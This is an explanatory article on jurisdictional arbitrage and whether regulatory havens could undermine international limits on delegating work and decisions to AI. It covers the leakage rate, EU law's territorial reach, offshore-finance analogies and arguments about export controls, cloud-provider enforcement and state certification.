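# Jurisdictional arbitrage and havens for unrestricted AI automation

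## What counts as a haven for AI automation

Jurisdictional arbitrage means arranging where an activity legally or physically takes place so that a weaker rule applies to it. Shipowners do this when they register vessels in Liberia, as do multinational companies when they book profits in Bermuda. Similarly, if some states agree to limit how much work and decision-making anyone may hand to AI, a firm that wants to hand over more could move its operations, place of incorporation or servers to a state that has not agreed to the limits.

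AI delegation means handing work or decisions to AI systems that act without a person approving each step. An airline delegates in this sense when its software agent rebooks passengers and pays refunds overnight, but an office worker who asks a chatbot for a draft, reads it and signs it does not. A delegation limit is a rule that caps AI delegation or requires human decision or oversight in some activity.

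A haven is a jurisdiction that attracts foreign activity by offering weaker rules than the places where its customers live or operate. A country with no AI law and no foreign firms is not a haven, even if it has stayed out of an international agreement. A haven can be large, and it can regulate other industries strictly. For example, a state could police its banks severely and still be a haven for automated insurance.

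Most writing on the subject concerns AI regulation in general, not limits on delegation. Tshilidzi Marwala's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (United Nations University, March 2026) compares AI developers with merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking further along the coast. Marwala argues that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome might move development to another, and that avoiding safety rules can then become a competitive advantage. He names no developer that has done this. He also has in mind audits of model development, whereas delegation limits apply to a model's use, and a firm can easily build a model in one country and deploy its agents in another.

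*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest case for limiting delegation to AI. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because none of them could run without human labour and thought. Firms need workers, so workers have wages to spend and can strike, and governments need taxpayers. Once AI does the work better or more cheaply, that dependence ends, and people's votes and purchases lose influence even if no AI system rebels. Competition drives this change because firms that keep strict human oversight lose ground to firms that cede control. Kulveit and colleagues therefore list mandatory human oversight of critical decisions as a possible remedy, but they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. They say that the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and that if only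 some countries adopt limits, the strongest economies may be those "where the population is most disempowered". This forecast rests on reasoning about incentives rather than on a measured trend. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share.

### What a firm can move

A hypothetical Dutch insurer sells home insurance to Dutch households. Its AI agents compare each claim with the policy and pay or refuse it, and nobody looks at the individual case. The Netherlands then passes a law requiring a person to decide every refusal. The insurer could move three things, and each move would escape different rules.

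The insurer could move its operations by having a subsidiary abroad take over the claims department, including the few people who configure the AI agents and deal with their failures. Dutch employment law would no longer cover that work, and neither would a delegation limit that applies to "claims handled in the Netherlands". The insurer would still be a Dutch company, with a Dutch board and a Dutch supervisor.

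The company could move its legal domicile, the jurisdiction under whose law it is formed, and leave the claims department where it is. This changes the rules on the company as a legal person, such as who may sit on its board, whether a human must direct it, and what its owners owe if it fails. Recent proposals in Argentina and Delaware concern companies run by AI. A rule on work done in the Netherlands would still apply after the move.

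The firm could instead move only the hosting, running its models and agents on servers abroad. It then avoids rules on data centres, such as a licence for large computing sites or a duty on the operator to keep logs for inspectors. Of the moves, this one has the least effect on the claims themselves, because the same department of the same company still refuses the same households. Sending their personal data abroad also makes the firm subject to data-transfer rules that did not apply before.

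The Dutch households stay where they are in all three moves. If the law instead forbids any insurer to refuse a Dutch household's claim without a human decision, none of the moves avoids the rule, at least on paper. This is a market-based rule, which applies to whatever firms sell or people use in a territory, wherever the firm produced it. Whether a firm can avoid a delegation limit by moving therefore depends a good deal on how legislators word the limit, apart from how mobile AI is.

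### How a state claims authority

Territory is the oldest basis for jurisdiction. A state governs what happens within its borders, so the host state, where an operation or server is located, always has a claim. Territory is also the basis a firm escapes most directly by moving.

Nationality is another basis for jurisdiction. The home state, where a firm is based, may regulate its own companies abroad, as the United States does when it forbids American companies to bribe foreign officials. A Dutch rule covering Dutch insurers wherever they handle claims would still apply if an insurer moved that work to the host state. It would no longer apply if the insurer changed nationality, which depends in some countries on where the company was formed and in others on where its managers run it.

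The market state, where the customers are, can base jurisdiction on sales or effects within its territory. For example, a foreign insurer that refuses a claim in Rotterdam has acted there, even if the AI agent, the server and the company are all elsewhere.

A state can make rules about conduct abroad more easily than it can enforce them. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. Dutch inspectors therefore cannot enter a foreign claims centre without permission, but Dutch authorities can fine the insurer's Dutch branch, seize its Dutch assets or revoke its permission to sell. The strength of a market-based rule thus depends largely on how much the firm values the market.

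Limits on delegating work to AI are hard to enforce at the point of sale, because the market state needs evidence of how the work was done, and that evidence may be in the host state. A customs officer can test a toy for lead, but a regulator cannot tell from a refusal letter alone whether a person or an AI agent made the decision.

### The leakage rate

Some activity will move or grow abroad under almost any limit, and the useful question is how much. The leakage rate is the increase in a restricted activity outside an agreement, divided by the reduction inside it that caused the increase:

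leakage rate = increase outside caused by the agreement ÷ reduction inside

Economists use the same ratio for carbon leakage, where climate policy in one place raises emissions in another.

Suppose that agents in the member states settle 100 million insurance claims a year with no human approval, and that an agreement cuts this by 60 million, to 40 million. In other countries the number rises from 50 million to 71 million. Of those 21 million extra claims, 6 million would have come anyway because insurers there were already adopting the technology. The agreement caused the other 15 million. The leakage rate is 15 ÷ 60, or 25%, and the world total is 45 million lower than it would have been without the agreement. At a rate of 100% the agreement would only have moved the activity, and above 100% it would have increased the total. In practice, the 6 million is the hard number to estimate, since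 nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement.

Leakage can occur without relocation. Of the 15 million claims, perhaps 10 million are ones that member-state insurers now route through subsidiaries abroad. The other 5 million belong to foreign insurers whose claims cost less to settle, which let them cut premiums and take customers. Counting departing firms would miss this third. A home-state rule that applied to domestic insurers' operations abroad would stop the relocation but could increase their foreign rivals' advantage. A market-based rule would cover both groups, but only for policyholders who live in the member states.

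The 25% rate also measures quantity rather than harm, so it understates the damage if the claims that leak are the ones in which a mistake ruins somebody.

### Which limits exist

No general international agreement limits AI delegation. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026) found that most initiatives to manage AI risk remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law. The closest things to delegation limits are partial rules, and two of the best known are the European Union's.

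Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects for them. The exceptions are decisions necessary to a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An insurer that relies on the contract or consent exception, for example, must still let a customer who asks reach a human and contest the outcome, but it doesn't need a human to review every refusal. The GDPR also covers firms outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in it.

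The EU AI Act of 2024 adds human-oversight duties for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* lists examples such as systems that assess whether someone can get a medical treatment, a job or a loan to buy an apartment. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and the organisations that use them ("deployers") must assign competent staff to do so. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

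Insurance is one area that the Act covers only in part. The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains that deployers must assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use high-risk systems to set insurance prices. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, but it does not mention settling claims. The imaginary Dutch insurer's agents would probably fall under the GDPR alone.

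The oversight duties do not bind anyone yet, because an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, deferred the high-risk rules (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*). The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

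The Act's territorial scope matters more for arbitrage than its timetable, and it combines the bases described above. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the Act covers deployers in the Union and providers that put AI systems on the Union market, wherever those providers are based. It also covers providers and deployers in other countries when the system's output "is used in the Union". Legislators had outsourcing in mind when they wrote this last provision. *Recital 22*, on the European Commission's website, describes a Union firm that hires a foreign contractor to do work using a high-risk system. The contractor processes data sent from the Union and returns only the output, which would escape the Act without this provision. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how firms might sidestep the Act, connects this reach with the duty of foreign providers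 to appoint an authorised representative.

*The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) points out that the recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the Union, while the binding article refers only to output that "is used" there. A foreign firm whose output reaches the Union without its knowledge falls under the article as written, but it could cite the recital in its defence, since courts read the articles in light of the recitals. On either reading, the Act does not cover a company outside the Union whose agents serve only customers outside it, nor does it cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

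Military use is the one area of AI in which the United States and China have announced some common ground. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent also gave a narrower version, that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved, which would leave smaller operations open to delegation. Voice of America (November 2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained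 how it would work. The two leaders differed on AI in general, and nothing they said or agreed to binds commercial firms. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Other governments have signed broader, non-binding statements. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The signers include Ireland, Singapore, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, which all court foreign companies and could plausibly become host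 states. The main message of a UN summit in Barbados on November 23 was that AI development should be human-centric and well governed, according to the Finnish transport ministry (Telecompaper, *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*).

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, 2026 commits frontier developers to disclosing known risks, supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate", and building mechanisms for shutting down models within their control (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The signers name growing autonomy as a source of risk, but they don't limit how much can be delegated to AI or specify any activity in which a person must make the decisions.

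Official lists of the signers differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Dutch government's list, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits one company, Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the declaration is still open to endorsements, which may explain the added states. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that Bessent joined the discussions but that the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. If the signers turned the declaration into a binding delegation limit among themselves, its largest non-parties would be the United States and China, the two countries competing for the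 lead in AI.

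## The argument that havens will defeat limits on AI delegation

On the pessimistic view, a binding limit on AI delegation agreed by a group of states would fail even if every member enforced it honestly, because firms would do the restricted work in a state outside the group and keep serving the same customers. People who hold this view mostly have other rules in mind, including taxes, so their reasoning needs some adapting to fit AI delegation.

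### The comparison with offshore finance

Nussbaum (2023), a security scholar and former intelligence analyst, makes a version of this argument in *Offshore*. Nussbaum thinks people who compare AI with nuclear weapons have given too little attention to the comparison with money laundering. An oligarch's yacht can be moored in Sardinia under a Panamanian title and belong to a Cayman shell company, which belongs to a Jersey company, which belongs to a Liechtenstein trust. No single tax authority or police force can reach the whole chain.

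His AI equivalent is a firm that wants to swing an election in a neighbouring country by selling one of the parties text from a generator with no safeguards. The firm's home state forbids this, so a holding company in Bermuda runs the model, under licence from a firm in Ireland, in a data centre it leases in Brazil. The training data come from a country with little privacy protection, and the profits go to a shell company in Guernsey. Investigators would need help from several governments, some of which earn money from the arrangement.

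Nussbaum's next example is shipping. Cargo ships are enormous and easy to track, yet their owners register them in Panama or Liberia to avoid stricter rules on safety, tax and working conditions. He reasons that software owners should find it even easier to choose their regulator, because software is less visible.

That works for rules that come with a ship's flag or a company's place of registration. It doesn't show that an owner can escape the rules of the port where the ship unloads, which are shipping's closest equivalent to a market-based rule. The election example also suits the argument unusually well, because the customer wants secrecy and the operator needs nobody's permission to sell. The hypothetical Dutch insurer, by contrast, needs a licence and has policyholders who will complain.

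Nussbaum concedes that in 2023 the most effective systems belonged to large firms with a lot to lose. He expected trouble mainly as models became smaller and cheaper and spread to less cautious organisations. He thinks the number of firms that go offshore will be enough to "seriously undermine" regulation, though he does not expect every firm to go. He proposes making large technology companies police their customers, as banks must, with support from cross-border task forces, journalists and whistleblowers, but warns that this "may not work very well".

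### Why AI would make firms more mobile

Offshore finance moves money and paperwork, but a firm's work has been harder to move because the people who do it have homes. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* examines whether AI will do for mental work what the shipping container did for manufacturing. As AI agents produce more of a firm's output, more of its labour "can hop between datacentres". The firm's choice of country then depends more on electricity prices, regulation and the supply of computing capacity for running models.

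The magazine gives Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, as an example of what follows. By its account, a company needed its shareholders' unanimous consent to leave until 2022, and has since needed only a simple majority. Tesla and SpaceX have reincorporated in Texas, and Dropbox chose Nevada. Delaware gets about a third of its revenue from companies' franchise taxes, so it can't ignore such departures. The magazine argues that governments race to the bottom to win firms' business wherever firms have this much choice.

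One consequence, which the magazine does not draw, is that the firms that delegate most would lose most from a limit on delegation and could also leave most easily. If the Dutch insurer employs 400 claims handlers, moving the department abroad means redundancies, recruitment and a bad year. If AI agents do the work and six engineers look after them, the move may require little more than a new server contract and flights for the engineers. A state that waits until delegation is widespread before limiting it will probably face more mobile firms than one that acts early.

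Inference Magazine qualifies its claim. It is unsure whether all-AI firms will exist, and it grants that headquarters, managers, shareholders and the need to do business in major markets still keep companies where they are. In science, its illustrative case, it expects existing laboratories to keep much of the work at first because they have the equipment and know-how. It describes a general trend and makes no narrow prediction. Its worry is also a different one, that Europe will miss out on growth, which it thinks Europe can fix.

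### Why some states would take them in

Davidson and Rees-Mogg (1997), in *The Sovereign Individual*, expected that firms able to move would have many places to go. They argued that states can tax and regulate because they can threaten people and seize property, and that encrypted online commerce would put much of the world's wealth out of states' reach. They called cyberspace "the ultimate offshore jurisdiction". Governments would have to treat citizens as customers and charge no more than their services were worth, which the book calls the "commercialization of sovereignty". Small enclaves would do best because they can tailor their terms to a few able people more easily than a continent can. Governments would resist, but their methods would work "only temporarily, if at all".

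The book predicted that the capacity to tax would fall by 50 to 70%. Nearly thirty years later, no such fall has occurred in the rich countries. Peter Thiel, the technology investor, admires the book, but he concedes in his 2020 preface that Davidson and Rees-Mogg missed the rise of China. They had expected jurisdictions like Hong Kong to flourish, and China crushed it. Thiel adds that AI could in theory let a government control an entire economy from the centre, which is nearly the opposite of what the book forecast. He still counts competition between jurisdictions among the trends at work.

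Hong Kong's fate suggests that a small jurisdiction can sell its laws only while larger ones let it. Palan argues in *History of tax havens* that havens need a world of nation states, whereas Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected them to flourish as the nation state died. He describes a tax haven as a state that uses its sovereign right to write laws to attract foreign clients. The strategy works only if other states respect that right and clients can easily do business across borders. It appeals most to the smallest jurisdictions, and newcomers have often copied the statutes of the leading havens and then competed for very thin margins. Closing one haven may therefore achieve little if another jurisdiction can adopt the same law.

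In *Tax Havens and the Commercialization of State Sovereignty*, Palan (2002) argues that tax havens arose from attempts by jurists and policymakers to reconcile national law with a market that crosses borders, not from excessive taxation and regulation by post-war governments. If the same holds for AI, mild limits on delegation would not prevent havens from appearing, though they might leave them with fewer customers.

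Palan's evidence supports the pessimists more on moves of legal domicile than on moves of the AI agents themselves. He describes most of the seventy or so havens in the counts he cites as "mere booking centers" for London, Tokyo and New York. They sold a legal location while the business went on elsewhere. A small state could sell legal domicile to AI-run companies in the same way, with a statute and a registry, but to host the agents it would need data centres and the power to run them. Palan also thinks havens can be controlled, and recommends an international code of conduct that would make it possible to trace assets to their real owners.

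The version of this argument closest to AI delegation comes from company law. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that anyone can in effect give a computer program legal personhood by putting it in control of a limited liability company. The program could then own property and make contracts through the company. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki considers what would happen if a government tried to forbid this by requiring human control, which would be a full limit on delegation. Companies could quickly re-register elsewhere. Governments, particularly in the United States, cannot tell who controls the companies they charter, and competition for incorporation business discourages them from asking. LoPucki concludes that regulating algorithmic control is "virtually impossible for any government" and that the competition leads to "no meaningful regulation at all".

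This argument is strong for legal domicile but much weaker for everything else. An insurer controlled by a program would still need Dutch permission to sell policies in the Netherlands, wherever it was registered. But LoPucki mainly feared companies engaged in crime or terrorism, which would not apply for permission.

### How regulators and firms respond to each other

These accounts concentrate on how firms move and how havens welcome them. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) also models what the regulating state does next. It treats regulation as a game played over repeated rounds and begins with a single country.

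The government moves first. If it decides to regulate, it normally starts with conduct on its own territory, where it has inspectors and police and can enforce rules most easily. Firms then comply, leave the market, or evade the rules by moving the activity to a state with lighter ones while still hoping to supply customers in the first state. Evasion is hard for bulky goods, which customs officers can seize, and much easier for digital services. Google, for example, scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where the fair-use doctrine protected it. European copyright law did not apply to the scanning, although Europeans could use the result.

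Once the government notices the evasion, it can tolerate it, or it can enforce harder and extend its law to conduct abroad. Congress extended American law in 2018, after an appeals court had ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe. The CLOUD Act requires American companies to produce data under a warrant or subpoena wherever they store it. In the insurance example, the Dutch parliament would switch to a market-based rule.

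The game has four possible outcomes within the country: no regulation, compliance, a mixture of compliance and evasion, or withdrawal from the market. The pessimists in effect predict a mixture with more evasion than compliance.

Firms can create havens as well as look for them. A firm that profits by moving can share the profit with the host state through jobs, taxes and fees, which gives that state a reason to keep its rules weak. Lancieri and his co-authors class this as a form of regulatory capture. If the Dutch insurer saves €10 million a year by moving and €2 million of that reaches the host state, both gain, but wrongful refusals harm Dutch households, who have no vote in the host state. The article's historical example is Ireland. As technology companies settled there, the government had more and more reason to lower taxes and regulatory demands at the expense of other EU countries,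 and Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched its incentives.

Regulating states can respond by extending their laws abroad, but if many do so, firms face overlapping and sometimes conflicting duties. A firm may have to build a different product for each country and lose economies of scale. The outcome depends on how far governments disagree and how much scale matters to the industry. The article does not discuss delegation limits, but the last column below applies the four global outcomes to them.

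| Global outcome | When it arises | Example from Lancieri and colleagues | A delegation limit under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Adapting a product costs little, and states tolerate some arbitrage | Consumer protection | Each state limits delegation at home and accepts some leakage |
| International harmonisation | Divergence costs a lot, and governments can bridge their differences | Antitrust policy | Most states adopt a similar limit, and few havens remain |
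| Unilateral imposition (the "Brussels effect") | Scale matters, and other governments don't much mind the strict rule | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C after an EU mandate | Firms keep human approval everywhere because one large market demands it |
| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the loss of scale | Content moderation | Firms run a different process in each country or leave some markets |

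For AI they predict fragmentation, with occasional bursts of cooperation among like-minded countries, because governments regard AI as a matter of security and sovereignty and so are unlikely to accept the EU's rules or agree on common ones. Broad harmonisation would need something like a consensus that AI threatens humanity as nuclear weapons do, and in 2025 they saw none. The autumn 2026 declarations on human control are a small step towards such a consensus, but they are not binding.

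A superpower can be a haven in this game. In a shorter summary of the model, Lancieri and colleagues suggest that President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several of the previous administration's AI safety measures, may invite firms to move operations to the United States. The danger they rank highest is that companies will play governments off against each other until rules converge on what industry wants.

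Even so, the model supports the pessimists less than terms like evasion and capture suggest. The article calls evasion "a relatively rare scenario", even among digital firms, partly because firms know that governments have powerful ways to retaliate. Fragmentation is also a poor outcome for a haven whose customers live elsewhere. If the Netherlands insists on its own rule for every insurance policy sold there, even if that reduces trade, an insurer gains little by running its AI agents from an island. The pessimistic conclusion holds only if governments disagree enough to offer different rules but still keep their markets open to one another's firms.

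### The premises

Put together, the case has four premises:

1. AI work is mobile. A firm can move delegated work, or the company responsible for it, for less than the limit would cost.
2. Some state gains by hosting that work, and keeps its rules weak in order to attract it.
3. The firm can still serve customers in the states that have the limit.
4. One haven is enough. A single permissive state can take in so much of the work that the limit achieves little.

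If all four hold, a delegation limit fails unless nearly every state joins it.

Whether AI work is mobile is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for a registration, a server and a whole claims department. Whether some state gains by hosting the work is also an empirical question. The host's gain has to exceed the harm market states can do to it in retaliation, and Palan's condition that other states respect the host's sovereignty may not hold if the haven seriously antagonizes them.

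Whether firms in havens can reach customers elsewhere depends partly on how legislators word the limit. A limit could cover any firm that sells into a country, wherever the firm runs its AI. Whether regulators could detect breaches of such a rule is an empirical question. The argument that havens will defeat limits holds only if regulators usually could not, or if governments are too timid to write the rule.

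The claim that one haven is enough depends on a fact, how much activity one haven can handle, and a judgement, how much leakage counts as defeat. A registry can take in almost any number of companies, and a website can serve one more reader at almost no cost, but an AI agent uses chips and electricity for every claim it settles. Some governments would consider a limit with a leakage rate of 25% a success. Nussbaum does not quantify "enough", and neither LoPucki nor Inference Magazine estimates how much activity would move.

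One variant of the argument does not depend on access to customers. Kulveit and colleagues feared that highly automated economies would come out strongest, and such economies could outgrow the states that kept their limits without selling anything to them. A market-based rule offers no protection against that, but the variant depends on a separate empirical premise that delegating without limits makes an economy grow so much faster that the cautious states lose power.

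## The argument that AI firms cannot escape the states they depend on

The opposing view is that AI work is not mobile. An AI agent is software, but it runs on chips that a handful of companies design and make, in data centres that a few large cloud firms operate, and its owner needs banks that handle dollars. A firm that moves to an island still needs all three. If the few states that control these supplies agree on a delegation limit, they can cut off any firm that moves elsewhere to exceed it. Most people who make this argument are thinking of the companies that develop AI models, not the far larger number that delegate work to those models.

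### What the United States could do to a departing developer

The most detailed version of this argument is *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable models, might want to escape the American government's control because of strict safety rules or after a quarrel like Anthropic's with the Pentagon. To become independent, it would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property abroad. If it moved its headquarters but kept renting American data centres, the government could give its orders to the data centres' owners.

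The U.S. president could use the Export Administration Regulations to stop an AI company from moving its chips abroad. The regulations cover advanced AI chips, and the president can change them without Congress. Shipping a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if the company doesn't sell it. Replacements would be hard to find, because the government can threaten to cut chip manufacturers off from American equipment and software if they supply the company. The government has already used the regulations to restrict sales to Huawei.

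Under a second law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president may respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad by freezing assets and blocking transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Redwood Research thinks that losing control of frontier AI would probably count as such a threat. Even a company that left its chips behind would need foreign landlords, banks or contractors, and the government could block its dealings with them. Redwood also reads the law as allowing the government to block the transfer of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Executives who defied such orders could go to prison.

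The legal basis looks least certain for the weights. IEEPA exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. Redwood Research does not discuss this exemption. Export controls on the weights themselves might avoid the problem.

A frontier developer could not leave the United States quietly, because it would have to move millions of AI chips and hundreds or thousands of employees. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand. Any American cloud firm, bank or shipping company that helped would also be breaking the law. The developer could instead abandon its American assets and start again abroad with whatever its staff remembered, but it would lose its model weights, its American investors and its accounts at every international bank that wants to do business in the United States. Redwood Research expects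 that a company that did this would lose its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead.

This argument assumes that the government is willing to use its powers. Redwood Research compares a frontier developer leaving the country to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada, and expects officials, Congress and the public to support blocking it. Moving to an allied country would probably not put the developer beyond American pressure either. The United States has pressed foreign banks to disclose Americans' holdings, and has used secondary sanctions to force European compliance with its measures against Iran. The present administration has been fairly lenient about selling chips abroad, but those sales earn money for American companies, whereas a developer's departure would not.

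This is why Redwood Research thinks a threat to leave gives a developer little leverage. Suppose, for illustration, that a new rule would cost a developer a tenth of its value, while leaving would cost it more than half and might put its executives in prison. A government that knows this can pass the rule and expect the company to stay. The same reasoning applies whenever leaving is worse for the company than complying, which seems true for a frontier developer in the United States under almost any rule that doesn't close the business.

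### What companies have threatened

AI companies warn governments that they may relocate, but they seldom threaten to cut all ties with the United States. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri collects several of these warnings while criticizing the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that this belief depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a lead won by deregulation lasts, that oversight slows developers substantially, and that reaching the frontier first brings more security than hasty deployment destroys. Companies support the second assumption by warning that oversight will drive away talent and capital.

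Two of Abiri's examples are not about firms moving to escape regulation. In a submission to the White House's science office, OpenAI (2025) listed "regulatory arbitrage being created by individual American states" among China's advantages. OpenAI complained that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, so Chinese rivals gain even if nobody moves. Abiri reads this as a warning that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to lightly regulated places. Anthropic wrote in its own submission that American developers "may be forced to relocate overseas", but the passage Abiri quotes is about a shortage of energy, not about regulation.

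OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) urges Britain to adopt a broad copyright exception for training AI models. It warns that investment in AI infrastructure "will flow to jurisdictions with regulatory environments that encourage AI development", and that researchers will follow. The threat concerned where OpenAI would build next, and the company had only a small research and engineering staff in Britain. It is much more believable than a threat to abandon the United States, because OpenAI could carry it out with little loss and no American law prevents it.

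In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Leaving would have meant giving up European customers rather than serving them from a haven. Within days, he said that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

Smaller firms may be more willing to leave. Abiri cites a Tech Nation survey in which 43% of British founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. But founders who consider moving may not do so, and the evidence he cites also mentions shortages of capital and specialist talent.

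Abiri answers the industry mainly with evidence that well-designed regulation need not slow innovation. Financial start-ups that tested products under a British regulator's supervision raised about 15% more funding. He follows the legal scholar Anu Bradford in blaming Europe's technology gap chiefly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for roughly six months while they assessed it, even though China is supposed to benefit from Western rules.

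These cases count against the idea that companies flee from rules as such, but they are weaker evidence about limits on delegation to AI. A clear approval procedure can save a company time, while requiring a person to decide every refused claim removes the saving that led the insurer to buy AI agents.

### Cloud providers as enforcers

Blocking a company's exit is a crude way to enforce a delegation limit, since a firm can break the limit without moving. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose more targeted enforcement through cloud providers. AI companies often rent their compute, the chips and data centres that train and run models, from a small number of these providers. Under the proposal, the providers would have duties similar to those of banks, which governments already require to identify their customers and act against illicit payments.

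Under the proposal, providers would protect models from theft, keep records of how much compute each customer uses, verify what customers tell regulators, and in some cases enforce the rules by cutting off service. Providers already have much of the information this requires. Billing requires them to know how much hardware a customer uses, and technical data such as network traffic should help them tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one.

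The compute provider cannot learn much more without looking at the customer's code and data. This is a serious problem for limits on delegation, because an insurer's agents use about the same compute whether or not a person approves their refusals. Heim and colleagues suggest that future thresholds could consider an AI system's "ability to act with limited direct supervision", but they leave how to measure this to further research. They have some hope for confidential computing, which uses special hardware to let a customer prove one fact about its workload without revealing the rest. This might show that someone clicked "approve", but not that they had read the claim.

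The proposal covers only the most capable models. It also leaves out services that sell access to ready-made models, which is how an insurer would probably buy its agents. Heim and colleagues think the same methods could help with those services, though. They warn that the proposal's success depends on many countries adopting it, because AI activity could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight.

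The nationality of the providers offers a partial answer. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 48% of them by investment value, and Chinese companies 5%. The American government can claim jurisdiction over its own companies abroad, so Richardson and colleagues added these projects to the 54% of world capacity that another estimate places on American soil:

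potential American legal reach = 54% + (46% × 48%) ≈ 76% of the world's compute

The figure is rough because public sources named no operator for 36% of the investment, some projects were only plans, Chinese data centres are hard to count, and data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024. A legal claim also does not guarantee control, because the host state may tell the operator to refuse. Still, a firm would have difficulty finding a host beyond American influence. Richardson and colleagues found over $10 billion of projects with no known American or Chinese operator in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, but every AI project whose graphics chips they could identify used American designs.

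### Certifying states instead of firms

A haven with its own data centres would still want to trade. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose making that trade conditional on certification by an International AI Organization, which would certify states rather than firms. Its auditors would check whether a state had adopted agreed minimum standards and whether its regulators could enforce them. National regulators would still deal with the companies, which should reassure governments worried about industrial secrets.

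The other members would penalize an uncertified state by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from that state, and they could also stop exporting advanced chips to it. Aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits each country's safety oversight. If American regulators find that a country falls short of the agency's standards, they can bar all of that country's airlines, even the careful ones, from operating in the United States.

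Certification would make it riskier for a state to become a haven. In the earlier example, the host state gained €2 million a year from one Dutch insurer that wanted weak rules. Under certification, it would risk the exports of all its companies that use AI, and most of them would have good reason to lobby against the haven policy. The market state would also have less to prove. A Dutch regulator would only have to show that a foreign agent was working from an uncertified state, not how it decided a particular claim. That is still difficult with a digital service, and Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical products.

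International agreements are often weakly enforced because punishing a violator burdens the member that does it, and each member would rather leave it to the others. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a member that failed to impose the required trade restrictions would lose its own certificate. The arrangement holds up as long as the large markets stay in it. They warn that if one left, others might follow, and the regime could fall back on voluntary enforcement or collapse.

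Trager and colleagues designed the scheme for frontier AI, though they think it could apply more broadly. It would license large training runs, the firms behind them and big data centres. It also depends on governments agreeing on minimum standards. For delegation, they would have to decide, for instance, whether a person must approve every refused claim or only review a sample.

### Ordinary firms, and a home state that stays out

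The hypothetical Dutch insurer owns no advanced chips or model weights, so export controls could restrict very little of what it has. If it moves its claims department to a subsidiary abroad and rents an American model over the internet, the United States loses nothing and an American company gains a customer. Running a finished model also takes far less compute than building one, as Trager and colleagues point out, so many more firms and countries can do it.

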